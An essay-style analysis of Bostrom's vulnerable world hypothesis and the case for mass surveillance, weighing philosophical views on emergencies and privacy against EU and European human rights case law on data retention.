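Bostrom compares human invention to drawing balls from a giant urn, with no way to put a ball back. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and others have been various shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom puts down to luck.

His main thought experiment, "easy nukes", begins in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Building a bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. In the thought experiment, anyone could instead cause a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Szilard would want to keep this secret, but to persuade other physicists to stop publishing, he would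 have to tell them why. If the US government closed its physics departments, some of the dismissed physicists would work out the secret, and scientists abroad would discover it independently.

The government could also try to confiscate all glass and batteries, but it would probably get the political support only after several cities had been destroyed, and people would hide some of the materials. In Bostrom's optimistic version, civilisation survives without glass or electricity, under a regime of paid informants, police raids and executions on the spot. In the pessimistic version, societies split into factions that fight with nuclear weapons until nobody can build them any more.

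### What the hypothesis states

According to the vulnerable world hypothesis, continued technological development will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

1. States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for individuals or small groups to break the law, even when more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes what they are doing.
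2. There is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, particularly where countries' vital security interests are involved.
3. People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

Bostrom sets the threshold for devastation below human extinction. He reasons that even people very suspicious of government surveillance would presumably accept much more of it if it were truly necessary to prevent the occasional destruction of whole regions. The threshold is still very high, since the death of 15 per cent of the world population would be, as a proportion, more than double the combined toll of both world wars and the 1918 influenza pandemic.

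A technology that can destroy only one city per use can still be a black ball, because if it is easy enough to use, hundreds of people may each destroy a city independently. A more destructive technology can be a black ball even if it is harder to use. Bostrom imagines a team of five semi-skilled people who need a year to build one small nuclear device. Most cities would probably survive in that world. If the same team could spend the year making a pathogen that killed billions after a single release, civilisation would probably last only a few years.

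He regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

### Which dangers surveillance would address

Bostrom divides civilisational vulnerabilities into four types, and surveillance of individuals is central to only one of them.

| Type | Bostrom's example | Source of the danger | Would watching individuals help? |
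|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | Easy nukes | Individuals or small groups can cause mass destruction | Yes, it may be essential |
| Type 2a | A "safe first strike", in which the nuclear power that attacks first escapes retaliation | Powerful states have an incentive to cause mass destruction | Doubtful, and it might make matters worse |
| Type 2b | Global warming several times more severe than it really is | Very many people each have an incentive to do slight damage | Usually unnecessary |
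| Type 0 | A physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet | A hidden risk that nobody intends | Little, since there is no plotter to find |

Damage from emissions builds up slowly, so a state can punish polluters afterwards and tolerate a few who escape. The danger of a first strike comes from the governments that would run the surveillance. Bostrom notes that the bloodiest wars between states depended on governments using their great control over their own populations to tax, conscript and spread propaganda. Both problems call mainly for stronger global governance.

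When mass destruction is easy, the usual precautions can all fail together. Secrecy does not stop other people from rediscovering a dangerous idea. Controls on materials work well when an ingredient is rare, as plutonium is, but not when every household has it. Deterrence cannot stop people who are willing to die, even if they are certain to be caught. The remaining option is to intercept attackers while they are preparing, and if anyone could be an attacker, this means monitoring everyone.

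Universal surveillance means monitoring everyone in every country. If one malicious release of a pathogen could kill billions, a single state that refused to monitor its citizens would endanger all the others. Bostrom compares such a state, even one that refuses because its constitution protects privacy, to a failed state that harbours pirates and terrorists.

Bostrom describes a case in which universal surveillance passes the necessity step of the proportionality test. It passes because he assumes that the weapon is easy to make, its ingredients are everywhere, and some people cannot be deterred. If a real technology lacked one of these features, a narrower measure might work. For example, if making a deadly virus required a rare machine, it might be enough to monitor those machines.

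### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what very intensive surveillance might look like. It is named after an eighteenth-century prison design in which a guard could see every cell. Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag uploads encrypted video and audio, and software classifies what the wearer is doing. If something looks suspicious, the software passes the feed to a "freedom officer", who can question the wearer through the tag or send a drone or the police. People may take the tag off only in places that have their own sensors. The software blurs intimate parts of the body, and both people and machines monitor the officers for abuse. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names to remind readers of the other ways a state could use such a system.

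Parts of universal surveillance have become easier since 2019. Bostrom told UnHerd in 2023 that governments could already collect huge numbers of messages but needed an analyst to read any one person's. AI, he said, could analyse everybody's at once. *Toward Resisting AI Enabled Authoritarianism* (2025) describes governments using machine learning to monitor behaviour in much finer detail and to intervene before anyone has acted.

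Bostrom's well-known figure of around $140 per person a year is a threshold, not an estimate of what universal surveillance would cost. He calculates that if the price fell to that level, monitoring the entire world would cost less than 1 per cent of world GDP. He thinks the system would then plausibly save money, because it could nearly eliminate many forms of crime.

At $140 each, equipment for 8 billion people would cost about $1.1 trillion a year. If preventing a death is worth $10 million, as in the earlier example, then even ignoring the savings on crime, the equipment would be worth its price if it removed a yearly risk of about one in 9,000 that a billion people would die. However, the burden of living with the tag is probably greater than the price of the equipment. If people would on average pay $5,000 a year to be rid of the tag, the yearly risk would have to be about one in 240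 to justify both. In a world where easy nukes already existed, the risk would be far higher than either figure. It is much harder to say whether the risk today is anywhere near them.

Bostrom also suggests that frightened governments without a complete monitoring system might jail anyone who, according to unreliable indicators, had a greater than 1 per cent chance of trying to destroy a city. He predicts that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would probably strongly support jailing a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. He also finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the undeterrable residual. At one in a million, there would be 8,000 such people worldwide, and jailing them all at this ratio would also imprison 800,000 innocent people.

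This prediction about public opinion does not show that the policy would be right. Bostrom mentions two milder versions in his notes. A state could bar people under weak suspicion from the necessary equipment, or require only people on a long list to wear the tags. Either would be much less intrusive than watching everyone, but could fail badly if it missed attackers.

### Building the system before it is needed

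Bostrom argues that waiting until a black ball appears before building a reliable Panopticon may leave too little time. The system would take many years to build, but the warning could be as short as hours or days. He imagines a case in which a leading laboratory publishes an article, and a week later a blogger explains how anybody could use the result to cause mass destruction.

He also does not trust governments to act quickly once they see a danger. During the Cold War both superpowers accepted that nuclear annihilation was a real possibility, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. This suggests that states would be slow to cooperate on a worldwide surveillance system, but it is weaker evidence about domestic surveillance, which governments have often expanded quickly after an attack.

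He suggests that states could build the capacity in advance and use very little of it at first. He concedes that this would create a system for "turnkey totalitarianism", and that the risk exists even if nobody intends to use the system that way. He quotes a warning about compulsory cameras in people's homes that officials could activate only with a warrant. Officials might respect the rules for many years, but the cameras would be hard to remove and very useful to a later government that ignored the rules.

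Bostrom thinks good design could reduce this risk, for instance by requiring several independent parties to agree before the system operates. He adds that a careful project begun in calm times might lower the risk of totalitarianism if it replaced a more dangerous one begun in a panic. That depends on how likely the panicked project was. A standby system would also protect people only if someone noticed the danger and switched it on before the first attacker acted. The shorter the warning, the more of the system has to be running already.

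### What Bostrom does and does not claim

Bostrom concludes that these considerations give a *pro tanto* reason to strengthen surveillance and preventive policing, meaning a reason that others may outweigh. Its strength is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He gives no verdict on whether more surveillance would be desirable overall. He says almost nothing about the disadvantages because he regards them as well known, and he asks readers not to infer that he thinks them weak. He later told UnHerd that a global surveillance dystopia that nobody could ever overthrow might itself count as an existential catastrophe.

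His reasoning also supports only the power to stop acts that a very large majority strongly condemns. It does not support watching for tax evasion or political dissent, although a Panopticon could detect both.

Press coverage left out much of this. After Bostrom described the Panopticon in a TED talk in April 2019, *Mass surveillance could save us from extinction, claims Professor*, in the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, reported that he had suggested implementing it. He told the newspaper that his paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance" but observes that a *general* capacity to survive black balls would require extremely effective policing supported by mass surveillance. The misreading is understandable, since the list of policy implications at the front of the paper bluntly states the need for worldwide surveillance. But even there the claim is about a general capacity, and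 Bostrom recommends partial measures, such as closer oversight of biotechnology, as a prudent place to start.

### Persson and Savulescu on the right to privacy

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu had already connected surveillance with mass destruction in their book *Unfit for the Future* (2012). They observe that it is easier to harm people than to benefit them, and that technology makes harm easier still. According to Crompton (2014) in *Book Review*, they regard liberal democracies as particularly good targets and think that stronger security would reduce citizens' privacy. Their main remedy is "moral enhancement", or improving people's moral motivation through education and possibly drugs. But according to Sotala (2012) in *Book review*, they also think people should be ready to give up privacy to stop terrorists with weapons of mass destruction.

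Bostrom treats the loss of privacy as a harm to be weighed. Persson and Savulescu go further in *The Impossibility of a Moral Right to Privacy* (2022) and deny that anyone has a moral right to privacy. They define such a right as a right that other people not acquire certain information about you. They argue that acquiring information is something that happens to people rather than an action, as when their eyes are open and they cannot help seeing what is in front of them, and that nobody can have a duty about something they cannot control. They add that many Christians believe in a God who knows everything about everyone and is morally perfect. If people had a right to privacy, that belief would be contradictory, because God would constantly violate the right.

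Persson and Savulescu accept that the means of getting information and the uses people make of it can violate rights. Their argument therefore seems mostly irrelevant to surveillance powers, which consist of actions of these two kinds, such as hanging a camera around someone's neck, storing the recording and sending the police. God, by contrast, needs no camera to know what people do and, on the Christian view, never misuses what he knows.

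*The Irrelevance of a Moral Right to Privacy for Biomedical Moral Enhancement* also accepts that there can be good reasons for a *legal* right to privacy, and gives stalking as an example. It argues that people have no moral right not to be followed, but that the state may forbid following someone for a long time, because a person who takes that much trouble is probably planning something the victim would not agree to. The paper compares this to restricting weapon ownership, since owning a weapon is not wrong in itself but creates a risk. The same reasoning could justify strict legal limits on a state that records its citizens all day.

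Sotala mainly objects that the book overlooks how privacy protects harmless people. Someone with disturbing sexual tastes may never hurt anyone, yet would face harsh discrimination if others knew. The chilling effect could also grow over time, because once everyone could see everyone else being cautious, behaviour that used to be normal would begin to look suspicious. Sotala thinks the resulting unhappiness might easily outweigh even several nuclear terrorist attacks. This is a serious objection to giving up privacy because of terrorism, but several nuclear attacks would still fall far short of Bostrom's threshold. Hauskeller (2012), in *Unfit for the Future?*, thinks the book's diagnosis of humanity's problems is probably correct, but is still reluctant to give up a right that hinders more extensive state surveillance.

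### How many people want mass destruction?

Bostrom's argument works only if at least a few people would use a black ball. He points out that hackers already cripple city services for money, for political reasons or out of curiosity, and that al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to obtain nuclear and biological weapons. A sceptic can reply that most violent groups have goals they could not achieve if civilisation ended, so a government can deter or bargain with them. People who want destruction for its own sake are much rarer and perhaps less competent. Terrible attacks have been possible for decades, but very few people have carried them out.

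This record is more reassuring about existing weapons, which require skill, money or colleagues, than about a weapon that requires none of them. Bostrom also argues that the number of willing people matters less than one would expect, because nobody knows whether devastating civilisation would take one person with a pathogen or thousands with bombs. He therefore treats each tenfold range for the number needed, such as 1 to 10 or 10 to 100, as roughly equally likely. If there are 8,000 willing people and the number needed could be anything from one upwards, halving the group to 4,000 lowers the risk by about 8 per cent, within the 5 to 10 per cent that Bostrom suggests.

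The astronomer Milan Ćirković objects that the group's membership can change. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković proposes that totalitarianism radicalises a significant fraction of the group, so expanded surveillance might create some of the attackers it is meant to catch. The effect is named after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who invites aliens to invade the Earth after Red Guards beat her father to death. A novel is weak evidence, but the mechanism is plausible. However, if halving the group barely lowers the risk, doubling it barely raises the risk. Ćirković's worry therefore matters much more if Bostrom is wrong about the arithmetic, but then preventing radicalisation would also be a better alternative to surveillance than Bostrom allows.

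### Does such a technology exist?

The physicist Michael Nielsen calls the rival view the "Friendly World Hypothesis". It holds that any technology is extremely unlikely to make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even if policing and global governance stay as weak as they are. Many people find this obvious because a cheap and simple way to destroy the world sounds absurd. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, answers that the atomic bomb sounded absurd too. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry and was chief of staff of the US armed forces, said it would never go off.

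Nielsen also describes an imaginary planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Carbon dioxide puts out ordinary fires, so the inhabitants have never seen one. But burning magnesium is hot enough to break down carbon dioxide and release oxygen. Anyone who learned enough chemistry to make a little oxygen and a strong spark could start a fire that spread across the planet. Until then, the inhabitants would have no reason to suspect they lived in a vulnerable world.

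Nielsen disputes the argument that any simple recipe for disaster would already have occurred in nature. He says that chance has produced only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of matter, while a designer who understands the subject can search where the danger is likely to be. We also can't count on the energy being expensive, since he estimates that electricity with the energy of a one-kilotonne explosion would cost only about $50,000.

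All this shows only that a black ball is possible, not that one is likely. Neither Nielsen nor Bostrom gives a probability. The strength of Bostrom's reason depends on that probability, so someone who thinks the chance is one in a thousand can accept every step of his argument and still find little in it to support a Panopticon.

Ćirković doubts that Bostrom's urn is a good model. He argues that because technologies build on one another, researchers could map them and identify the dangerous ones in advance, much as a good mechanic knows which parts of a car are likely to fail. Society could then avoid developing those technologies. Bostrom partly agrees, and suggests imagining balls whose texture gives a clue to their colour. Ćirković admits that the map would be enormously complex but thinks the burden of proof is on those who call it impossible. A bigger difficulty may be that attackers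 could also use the map to find dangerous technologies. Nielsen recalls that the weapons designer Ted Taylor described a crude nuclear bomb to a journalist in very general terms, and that another physicist went on to work out the design.

### Can defence keep pace?

Technological optimists expect dangerous inventions to be accompanied by defenses against them. Better vaccines and protective equipment might stop an engineered virus without surveillance, and faster progress would make them available sooner. Bostrom's definitions allow for this, because a period of vulnerability ends when affordable protection arrives. He and the optimists disagree about how long such periods would last.

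The main reply is that a defence has to be deployed as well as invented. An attacker may have to succeed only once, while a vaccine has to reach most of the world and people have to be wearing masks at the right moment. A $1 vaccine also may not help much if a new virus costs almost nothing to make. Some weapons may never have an adequate defence, and Bostrom suggests that nuclear weapons could be an example.

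Bostrom favours speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones, which he calls differential technological development. He thinks this can gain time but cannot by itself solve the problem if destruction has a permanent advantage. Nielsen is more hopeful about the approach but points out that nobody has worked out how to make it profitable. Safety benefits everyone, including people who contribute nothing, so markets supply too little of it. A government could tax technologies that impose risks on other people, as it might tax carbon. Nielsen notes that future harms raise a different problem from immediate ones, and a black ball might cause no taxable harm until it was too late.

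## The view that extreme emergencies change the rules

Bostrom expects people to accept much more surveillance if it would prevent a catastrophe. Many of them would say that strict limits on surveillance hold in ordinary times, even when breaking them would do some good, but that a looser rule applies once a threat is grave enough. They would not describe this as the ordinary weighing of harms and benefits with larger numbers. Philosophers have developed this threshold view mainly for killing in war, and the European Union's highest court has developed something similar for phone and internet records.

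### Supreme emergency

The American political philosopher Michael Walzer gave the best-known version in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). In just war theory, soldiers may not deliberately attack civilians, even to shorten a war. Walzer makes an exception for a "supreme emergency", a phrase he borrows from Winston Churchill. The danger must be close and of an extreme kind, such as the conquest of Britain by Nazi Germany. Walzer thinks Britain's bombing of German cities may have been defensible after the fall of France, when Britain had no other way to strike back. He thinks this defense no longer held by the middle of 1942, when the Soviet Union and the United States were in the war, but most of the German civilians killed by the bombing died after that.

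Walzer's exception is narrow. It ends when the emergency ends, even if the war goes on and the forbidden method would still be useful. He also thinks leaders who rely on it are guilty of a wrong, even though they had to commit it. A government that applied this view to surveillance would have to admit what it had done and stop as soon as it could.

Walzer's supreme emergency exception requires the danger to be close, which makes it hard to apply to threats from future inventions. It would seem to cover the last few days before an attack, but not the years that Bostrom's surveillance system would take to build.

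### Rights that hold up to a point

Walzer's exception is an example of threshold deontology. Deontologists believe that some acts are wrong even when they would have the best results. Threshold deontologists make an exception when respecting a right would lead to disaster. It is wrong to kill one innocent person to save five, for instance, but perhaps not to save a million.

The view is appealing because both alternatives lead to conclusions that are hard to accept. If rights are absolute, a government must let a city be destroyed even when searching its residents' phone records would save it. If rights are simply weighed against benefits, Waldron objected, they shrink a little whenever the benefits grow. A right that yields only above a threshold of harm gives people real protection in nearly every case without requiring anyone to accept a catastrophe.

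The argument does not transfer directly from bombing to surveillance, because the law already lets the state override privacy for ordinary reasons, such as catching a burglar. The natural place for a threshold is the rule that protects people who have given no grounds for suspicion. The state could watch only suspects unless the threatened harm exceeded the threshold, when it could also collect data about everyone else, provided the collection was still proportionate.

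Some versions of threshold deontology also set a lower threshold for less serious wrongs. This seems right for violations of privacy. If an extreme enough danger can justify killing innocent people, a lesser danger should be able to justify keeping a record of their phone calls.

Thomsen rejects the threshold view but still defends the comparison with war against some easy objections in *An Unexceptional Theory of Morally Proportional Surveillance in Exceptional Circumstances*. Walzer was writing about human enemies, but it would be strange if a natural disaster that threatened equal harm could not create an exception too. Covid-19, which killed roughly 0.7 per cent of the people it infected, may not have been a supreme emergency, but a pandemic as deadly as Ebola, which kills about half of known patients, presumably would be. Another difference is that Walzer relaxes the ban on attacking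 innocents, whereas the surveillance debate is about proportionality. But Thomsen notes that on one modern account the ban comes from proportionality, because harm to people who have done nothing to incur it counts for much more.

### Thomsen's two ratios

Thomsen then gives the view a precise form in order to test it. Below some threshold, surveillance must do more good than harm by a fixed ratio. At or above the threshold, a lower ratio is enough. For illustration he puts the threshold at 100 units of harm averted, and requires a ratio of 2:1 below it and 3:2 from there upwards. He then compares three programmes:

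| Harm averted | Cost of the surveillance | Ratio | Ratio required | Result | Good minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 60 | 1.50 | 2.00 | Fails | 30 |
| 99 | 50 | 1.98 | 2.00 | Fails | 49 |
| 100 | 66 | 1.52 | 1.50 | Passes | 34 |

The second programme averts almost as much harm as the third and does much less harm itself, yet only the third is permissible. People harmed because the state did not run the second programme could fairly complain that it had a better ratio of harm averted to harm caused, and a larger net benefit, than a programme the state was allowed to run. The threat grew by nine units between the first programme and the second without making the second permissible, but one more unit made the third permissible. Thomsen calls this "moral alchemy", a charge he takes from earlier criticism of threshold deontology.

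Every rule has a boundary, including Thomsen's. Under that rule, a programme that causes 100 units of harm passes if it averts 100 units and fails if it averts 99. But the net benefit is close to zero in both cases, so it matters little which side of the line a programme falls on. In the table, by contrast, the threshold view gives up a net benefit of 49.

The threshold view can be stricter than a constant ratio. For example, requiring 3:1 in ordinary times and 2:1 in emergencies is stricter than a constant 2:1 in ordinary times and identical in emergencies. Thomsen stipulates that neither ratio can fall below 1:1, so any surveillance that passes the two-ratio test also passes his own. Compared with his rule, the threshold view adds protection in ordinary times and removes some or all of that added protection in an emergency.

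### How to count threats and acts

Thomsen also objects that the result depends on what counts as one threat. A pandemic is millions of separate infections, none of which comes near the threshold alone, so a defender of the view has to add them together. If the total is 100 units of harm, a surveillance programme that would prevent it passes even if the ratio of harm prevented to harm caused is only 3:2. Now suppose another programme would prevent two unrelated disasters of 75 units each, causing 40 units of harm for each. It would prevent 150 units and cause 80, which is more good at a better ratio, but it fails because each disaster is below the threshold and 75:40 is less than the 2:1 required there.

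A defender could add the two disasters together as well. But then a government could reach the threshold by adding together enough burglaries. The view needs a principle for deciding which harms to combine, and Thomsen doubts that a plausible one exists.

The same problem affects acts of surveillance. Collecting one person's location for one day almost never prevents a catastrophe, so anyone applying the view has to judge the programme as a whole, and a good average can then hide parts that do more harm than good. Suppose a programme averts 99 units of harm and causes 56. Its ratio is about 1.77, so it fails. Officials then extend it to a remote region, which averts one more unit and causes ten. The enlarged programme averts 100 units and causes 66, so it passes, even though the extension did more harm than good. Under the continuous view, officials can assess each addition separately, and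 this one would fail.

### What a defender can reply

Part of the trouble comes from measuring the threshold by how much harm surveillance averts, whereas Walzer's threshold concerns the danger itself. If the danger has to reach 100, enlarging the surveillance programme cannot help meet the threshold, so the problem in the last example does not arise. But the defender must then say whether the size of a danger takes its probability into account. If it doesn't, a one-in-a-billion chance of human extinction is enough to keep the emergency rule in force permanently. If probability counts, even a threat to a billion lives can fall below the threshold when it is unlikely enough. Walzer avoids the choice by requiring a danger that is both extreme and close, which excludes most unlikely catastrophes.

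The sudden jump is also easy to remove. The required ratio could fall gradually, say from 2:1 for a threat of 100 to 3:2 for a threat of 200, so that a small difference in the threat never makes a large difference to the result. This version is close to the continuous view, but a catastrophe still changes the rate at which privacy can be traded for safety.

A better reason to keep a sharp line is that governments would have to apply the rule. Nobody can measure threats precisely enough to tell a 99 from a 100, and the agency that makes the estimate usually wants the power. If officials can argue for bulk collection case by case, each case will look reasonable, and courts will find it hard to contradict an intelligence service about the benefits. A rule that forbids bulk collection below a stated level of emergency removes most of those arguments, though it will sometimes block a programme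 that would have done good.

This is a good defence of a legal rule. Thomsen could accept it, since his argument is only about morality and he says that what the law should be is a separate matter. He suspects that the threshold view attracts people mainly because weighing is hard and emergencies leave little time for it. If so, that is also a reason to settle the rule in advance. But a clear line protects people only if officials cannot easily argue that they are already past it. European law has tested this for several years.

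### La Quadrature du Net

On 6 October 2020, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *La Quadrature du Net* on French and Belgian laws that required phone and internet companies to keep traffic data (who contacted whom and when) and location data about all their customers. The case is named after a French digital rights group that brought one of the claims. The court's press release, *The Court of Justice confirms that EU law precludes national legislation* (2020), sets out the reasoning.

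The Court first had to decide whether EU law applied. Several governments argued that it did not, because the EU treaties leave national security to the member states. The Court ruled that a law that imposes duties on communications companies falls under the EU's directive on privacy in electronic communications, even if its purpose is national security.

That directive makes communications confidential and allows exceptions, but the exceptions must not become the rule. The Court held that keeping everyone's traffic and location data as a precaution breaks this principle. It considered this intrusion particularly serious because the people affected have done nothing connected with the aim of the law.

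The Court then ranked the aims a government might have, and allowed more intrusive measures for more important ones:

| Aim | What the state may require of companies | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguarding national security | Keep everyone's traffic and location data, and analyse it automatically | A serious threat that is "genuine and present or foreseeable"; a time limit; binding independent review |
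| Combating serious crime and preventing serious threats to public security | Keep traffic and location data for particular groups or areas; preserve existing data on request; keep everyone's IP addresses | Objective, non-discriminatory criteria for choosing groups and areas; only as long as strictly necessary |
| Combating crime in general | Keep records of customers' civil identity | No time limit required |

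Here, "IP address" means the number that identifies the internet connection from which a communication was sent. In what is often called a "quick freeze," police who suspect a crime order a company not to delete data it already holds. A state may use the measures in any row for the aims in the rows above it, but not for those in the rows below.

The judgment defines national security as the protection of the state's essential functions and society's fundamental interests against activities, such as terrorism, that could seriously destabilise the country. The government needs solid grounds for believing it faces such a threat, and a general risk of unrest is not enough. But it does not have to identify a particular plot, as German law would require for a search through a whole population's records. The order must end after a foreseeable period, although the government can extend it if the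 threat persists. A court or independent body must be able to check that the threat exists and the safeguards are in place, and its decision must bind the government.

*Renewed debate on a future EU data retention framework* (Mildebrath and González Vidal, 2026), a briefing for members of the European Parliament, lists separate conditions for automated analysis. The software must use criteria fixed in advance rather than ones it learns for itself, the criteria must not discriminate, and a person must review every match.

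In *Privacy International*, a British case decided the same day, the Court ruled that a state may not make companies hand over everyone's traffic and location data to the intelligence agencies in bulk, even for the highest aim, national security. Companies may still have to store the data.

This threshold differs from Thomsen's because crossing it permits an otherwise forbidden method, which must still be strictly necessary and proportionate. His objection about small differences still applies. The threat from a terrorist group just serious enough to endanger national security can justify a year of records about everyone, but the threat from a criminal gang that kills more people cannot.

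### How France applied the judgment

The French case went back to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, which had asked the Court of Justice whether national security and strict controls on later access could justify keeping everyone's data. In April 2021 the Conseil d'État ruled that they could for the time being, because it found that France faced a serious threat from terrorism, espionage, foreign interference and violent extremist groups. It told the government to reassess the threat regularly and ruled out general retention of traffic and location data for fighting ordinary crime. But it considered the targeted retention that the Court of Justice had suggested neither technically feasible nor effective.

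The prime minister then issued *Décret no 2021-1363 du 20 octobre 2021* (2021), which ordered companies to keep certain connection data for a year because of a "grave and current" threat to national security. A second order, *Décret n° 2022-1327 du 17 octobre 2022* (2022), used the same words in its title and came just before the first year ended. The orders therefore ran without a break for at least two years.

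Two people asked the Conseil d'État (2023) to annul the second order, but the judges found that the prime minister had given sufficient reasons for it. Avril (2023), in a commentary on the decision, objects that the order did little more than assert the threat. The government may have had good evidence that it could not publish, and a threat can last longer than a year. But the Court of Justice intended review to test whether the threat was genuine, and review is a weak test when a government can pass it by repeating the same formula each October.

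L. M. Landerer, a scholar cited by Mildebrath and González Vidal, accuses France of "creatively exploiting" the national security exception. French prosecutors have affirmed a continuous threat since 1994, so general retention has in effect become the rule. Both of France's highest courts consider the approach legitimate. An emergency of more than thirty years is not what Walzer had in mind, and it weakens the argument that a fixed line stops officials from arguing their case. Officials now argue that the emergency continues, and they can keep records about everyone if they succeed once a year.

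According to the digital rights network EDRi, Belgium and Denmark adopted general data retention laws but presented them as "targeted". Mildebrath and González Vidal also report that some national authorities called their laws targeted only because the laws limited how long companies kept the data.

### What the later judgments changed

Two Court of Justice judgments in 2022 made the line between national security and serious crime firmer. The first concerned Graham Dwyer, whom an Irish court had convicted of murder partly on evidence from retained phone records. The European Commission suggested that particularly serious crime might count as a threat to national security. The Court rejected this because it would create an intermediate category between national security and public security. It also held that the police may not use data kept for national security to investigate serious crime.

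In the other case, *SpaceNet*, the Court rejected a German law under which companies kept everyone's traffic data for ten weeks and location data for four. These periods were short by European standards, but the Court confirmed that a shorter period does not make general retention acceptable for fighting crime, because even a few weeks of such data can reveal a great deal about someone's private life.

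The restriction on access matters because, once a state has everyone's records, its police will want them for other cases. Using data for purposes other than the one that justified collecting it is called function creep. France appears to allow a version of it. The police can freeze data that companies hold only because of the national security order, then use it to investigate serious crime. Mildebrath and González Vidal note that this conflicts with the Court's rule, and the French Senate acknowledged the legal uncertainty in a 2023 report.

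In April 2024 the Court moved in the other direction in the second *La Quadrature du Net* judgment, which concerned a French agency that identified people who shared copyrighted files online. The Court had previously treated general retention of IP addresses as a serious intrusion that nothing less than serious crime could justify. It now accepted such retention even for copyright infringement, if companies keep different kinds of data strictly apart so that nobody can combine them into a picture of someone's private life.

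Critics, including Rojszczak, think the Court underestimated how easily authorities can combine data. Mildebrath and González Vidal report that the Bavarian interior minister, Joachim Herrmann, supports the judgment and thinks quick freeze is no real alternative. The EU's data protection authorities warned that the reasoning could not justify wider retention of traffic and location data.

In September 2026 Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, an adviser to the Court of Justice of the European Union, gave an opinion on a Belgian law of 2022. According to the Court's *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026), he concluded that the law was incompatible with EU law because it covered a very broad set of data without truly separating the categories and left companies too much discretion. But he also suggested that states could keep everyone's traffic and location data for any purpose the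 directive recognises, if technical barriers actually prevented anyone from combining the data and the retention went no further than strictly necessary.

His opinion does not bind the judges, who have not yet ruled. If they follow it, the size of the threat will matter much less, because a well-designed system could keep everyone's data to fight crime even when national security is not under threat. This may be sensible if the barriers work. But a government facing a real emergency would have a strong motive to remove them, and the data would already be stored.

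### Proposals for a new EU law

The EU has had no common data retention law since 2014. The European Commission planned to finish an impact assessment in early 2026 and said it might propose a law by the middle of the year. *Towards new EU data retention rules* (González Vidal and Mildebrath, 2026) reported in July that the Commission had not published the assessment and that the prospects for a law had become less certain because at least one influential member state had reservations. The Commission appears not to have proposed a law by early December.

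Most governments want some kind of EU law but disagree about which aims matter most. According to a Council of the EU paper from November 2025, most wished to stay within the limits set by the Court, while some wanted to reassess necessity and proportionality as technology and crime change. González Vidal and Mildebrath report that the 15 governments that replied to a survey the same year considered targeted retention insufficient and agreed that national security should remain outside EU law. If they secured this exclusion, the Court could lose much of its power to check whether a claimed emergency is genuine, although the European Court of Human Rights could still review national measures.

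A German government bill would make internet providers keep everyone's IP addresses for three months and would introduce a quick freeze for certain traffic and location data. It was still before parliament on 16 November 2026, when the small Pirate Party, in *Quick Freeze statt Generalverdacht* (2026), urged members to reject the IP address rule. The bill relies on the lower ranks of the Court's scheme and does not require an emergency.

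### Derogation under the European Convention on Human Rights

Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights, a separate treaty with 46 member states, is a more explicit emergency rule. It allows a government to suspend some of its obligations in time of war or another "public emergency threatening the life of the nation", but only as far as the situation strictly requires. The government must notify the Council of Europe of the measures and the reasons for them. It can never suspend the bans on torture, slavery and retrospective punishment, or the right to life except for deaths from lawful acts of war. The right to privacy is not on this list, so a government can suspend it under the conditions above.

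In *Lawless v. Ireland* (1961), the European Court of Human Rights described such an emergency as an exceptional crisis that affects the whole population and threatens the organised life of the community. The court has left governments considerable discretion to decide when one exists. After September 2001, the United Kingdom derogated so it could detain foreign terrorism suspects without trial. Lord Hoffmann, one of nine judges who heard the challenge in the House of Lords, thought terrorism did not threaten the life of the nation. The others let the government's view stand, but most of them found the detention disproportionate and discriminatory because the power did not cover British suspects who posed the same danger.

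In *A. and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2009), the Strasbourg court agreed with both conclusions. It added that a state need not wait for disaster before it acts, and that an emergency can last for years. The court allowed states more leeway on timing than Walzer does, but it was strict about whether the government's response fitted the danger, so proportionality still constrains a government after it has declared an emergency.

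Governments seldom need Article 15 to justify surveillance, because the Convention's ordinary right to privacy already allows interference that is necessary for national security. Britain and Sweden have both intercepted communications in bulk without derogating. Derogation would matter more for something like Bostrom's compulsory cameras, which would be very hard to defend under the ordinary rule. Even then, the government would have to show that the danger was an exceptional crisis, and a small risk that somebody will release an engineered virus is closer to a permanent condition.

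### No separate rank for civilisational harm

National security is the highest aim in the EU ranking, and ordinary terrorism is enough to invoke it. A plot to bomb a train and a plot to kill a billion people can therefore have the same rank, much as they can receive the same score in Alexy's formula. A court could still consider the difference when deciding how long an order should last or whether a measure was strictly necessary. But the ranking does not provide stronger powers against the larger threat, and the ban on handing over everyone's data in bulk has no exception for it.

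The condition that the threat be "genuine and present or foreseeable" may matter even more than the missing rank. France can point to past attacks and known groups, but a government worried about a technology nobody has invented has only arguments like Bostrom's. A judge might reasonably call that danger hypothetical, however great its expected harm. As the law stands, a country with a long history of small terrorist attacks can justify keeping everyone's phone records more easily than a country whose scientists fear a virus nobody has made yet.

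## The view that even the gravest threat needs specific evidence

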